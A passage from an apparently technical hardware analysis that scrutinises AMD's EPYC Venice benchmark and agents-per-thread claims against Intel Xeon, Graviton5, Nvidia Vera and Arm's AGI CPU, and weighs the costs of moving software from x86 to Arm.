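- One 9996 runs 512 agents and completes 39.4 tests per second.

The 9996 runs 2.9 times as many agents as Vera but does only 2.2 times as much work, so each agent takes longer. If a training step accepts results for only 12 seconds, Vera delivers 176 results and the 9996 delivers none. A 96-core Venice processor would deliver 192 in 8.3 seconds. Without a deadline, the 9996 does the most work of the three.

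One thread can also serve several agents, because an agent doesn't need the CPU while the model is generating a response. If each agent uses the CPU a quarter of the time, a 9996 can handle about 2,000 agents. At 2 GB each, they need 4 TB of memory, the most a Venice processor supports without CXL, so memory can run out before threads do.

AMD acknowledges part of the problem in its June post, which says that sandboxes and cores "aren't directly equivalent", and in its July endnotes, which describe the thread count as a stand-in for a theoretical workload. Nvidia uses a similar shortcut, advertising more than 22,500 environments per rack, one for each core. AMD's method of counting threads would give 45,056 for the same rack.

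The count also gives AMD a 2.1-times lead over Intel in agents per watt. The 9956 has 1.28 threads per watt and the Xeon 6990E+ has 0.64, a ratio of exactly 2.0. AMD seems to have got 2.1 by dividing the rounded values in its chart, 1.7 and 0.8.

### Venice against Intel's Xeon

AMD's SPECrate 2017 score of 4,900 for two 9996s is 1.95 times the best official score for two Xeon 6980Ps, which is 2,510. The Xeon has half as many cores, so each of its cores does slightly more work than a 9996 core. But the 9996 does 1.63 times as much work per rated watt, and its list price is 7 percent higher ($14,904 compared with $13,955).

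AMD also compared two 128-core processors, both rated at 500 W. It estimates a score of 1,565 for its own 9756, 25 percent higher than the 1,255 it lists for Intel's 6980P. This is a fairer test of the cores than most of AMD's other comparisons, because each score uses the compiler from that processor's manufacturer.

The leads are larger in the application tests that AMD ran itself. The figures for NGINX, TPCx-AI, FAISS, the enterprise tools and the agent replay come from Tom's Hardware, and the rest come from AMD's endnotes.

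| Test | Xeon 6980P | Graviton5 | 9996 vs Xeon | 9996 vs Graviton5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGINX, requests per second | 10.2 million | 15.3 million | 2.83 | 1.88 |
| NGINX in virtual machines | 10.5 million | 15.9 million | 3.65 | 2.41 |
| TPCx-AI, use cases per minute | 1,750 | 2,445 | 3.42 | 2.45 |
| FAISS, queries per second | 316,069 | 119,179 | 2.38 | 6.31 |
| Enterprise tools, average | 2.28 million | 2.98 million | 2.65 | 2.03 |
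| Agent replay, average | 1.78 | 2.51 | 2.50 | 1.78 |
| MySQL in virtual machines | 15.5 million | 23.1 million | 2.63 | 1.77 |
| Redis in virtual machines | 42.6 million | 50.1 million | 2.91 | 2.48 |
| FFmpeg in virtual machines | 3.97 million | 7.38 million | 2.67 | 1.44 |
| OpenSSL in virtual machines | 552 million | 546 million | 2.51 | 2.55 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, tokens per second | 1,114 | Not tested | 1.37 | Not tested |

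The median lead over the Xeon is 2.65 times, well above the 1.95 on SPECrate. The programs differ, but the memory setup may also have widened the gap. In the virtual machines, AMD tested the Xeon with RDIMMs at 6,400 million transfers a second, although the processor supports MRDIMMs at 8,800 million. Software that needs a lot of memory bandwidth would run faster on a Xeon with MRDIMMs.

AMD has published a thread-count comparison with Intel's 288-core Xeon 6990E+, but no performance test against it. Futurum Group also criticizes the June comparison for lacking such a test. For workloads made up of many small, independent jobs, the 6990E+ is a closer match for AMD's 9996 than Intel's 6980P is.

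#### The smaller lead in AI inference

Two 9996s produced 1,528 tokens a second with the language model GPT-OSS-20B, and two Xeon 6980Ps produced 1,114. Venice's 37 percent lead is the smallest in the table. The Xeon was 46 percent faster per core, and Venice led by only 14 percent per rated watt.

A likely reason is that the Xeon has AMX, a set of circuits for multiplying matrices in BF16, the number format used in this test. AMD plans comparable instructions, called ACE, for the next EPYC generation. The Xeon also had faster memory modules, running at 8,800 million transfers a second compared with 8,000 million for Venice, though it had 24 memory channels and Venice had 32.

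AMD's setup could have lowered either processor's result. AMD ran its own AI library, ZenDNN, on both processors, and Intel's library might do better on the Xeon. It also used RDIMMs in the Venice server, and MRDIMMs would probably raise Venice's result. A buyer who wants to run language models on CPUs should test both processors with the best software for each.

### Graviton5 and Arm's AGI CPU

Graviton5 comes closer to Venice's speed than the Xeon does in most of these tests. With three quarters of the 9996's cores and one thread per core, it reaches 70 percent of the 9996's speed in FFmpeg and beats the 9965. It does badly in FAISS, possibly because its vector circuits are weaker or the software is less optimized. AMD rented the Graviton5 from Amazon, so its memory and settings differ from those of the other servers. For a cloud customer, the rental price for the same amount of work matters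 more than any of these ratios.

AMD estimates that two Arm AGI CPUs score 1,944 on SPECrate 2017. Two 9996s score 2.5 times as high. The AGI CPU is rated at only 300 W, but it still delivers fewer points per watt, at 3.24 compared with 4.08 for the 9996.

Even that lead may come from the compiler, because AMD used GCC 13 for the AGI processor and AOCC for Venice. With the same adjustment as for Vera, a pair of 9996s would score about 3,270 to 3,860 with GCC, or 2.7 to 3.2 points per watt. AMD's figures therefore don't show that Venice is more efficient than Arm's processor, and Arm's is worth testing wherever power is the main limit.

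### Moving software from x86 to Arm

An instruction set is the list of operations a processor can execute. Venice uses the x86 instruction set, so it runs existing x86 software unchanged. A program compiled for x86 doesn't run directly on an Arm processor, so someone has to recompile it or find an Arm version.

AMD argues in its architecture white paper that recompiling is only a small part of the cost of moving to Arm. A company may also have to check every library, rebuild its system images, get applications recertified, confirm that its suppliers support Arm, retrain staff and run two kinds of servers in parallel for a while. AMD adds that many problems turn up outside the application, in drivers, build files and monitoring tools. This is plausible, particularly for a company with old software whose developers have left.

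Nvidia says its Vera processor runs existing Arm software, including operating systems, containers and libraries. Amazon's Arm-based Graviton processor is in its fifth generation, so developers of common server software have had years to support Arm. Programs in Python, Java or JavaScript often need no changes, unless they rely on a library that exists only for x86.

Nvidia also argues that Vera lets an operator use one architecture and one set of tools throughout an AI data centre. This helps a company that already has Nvidia racks with Vera hosts, because it has to support Arm anyway. A company with x86 servers and Helios racks would get the same benefit from Venice.

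x86 compatibility still matters for servers that run AI agents. Code that an agent writes from scratch can run on either x86 or Arm, but an agent that repairs a company's x86 program has to test it on x86, or the test may miss faults that customers would see.

Whether a move from x86 to Arm saves money often depends on how many servers a company buys. Suppose the move costs $500,000 in staff time and testing, and Arm servers cost 15 percent less for the same work. A company that would otherwise buy 20 x86 servers at $75,500 each saves $226,500 on the servers, which is less than the move costs. A company that buys 200 saves about $2.3 million on them. The $500,000 and the 15 percent are both assumptions. Nvidia and Arm hadn't published prices when AMD made its comparison in July, so a buyer needs a quote to find the actual price difference.

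A company can estimate the first number cheaply by renting a Graviton5 server for a few weeks and moving one important application to it. The trial will reveal most of the missing libraries, unsupported products and broken build scripts before the company buys any hardware, though it won't show how fast Vera is.
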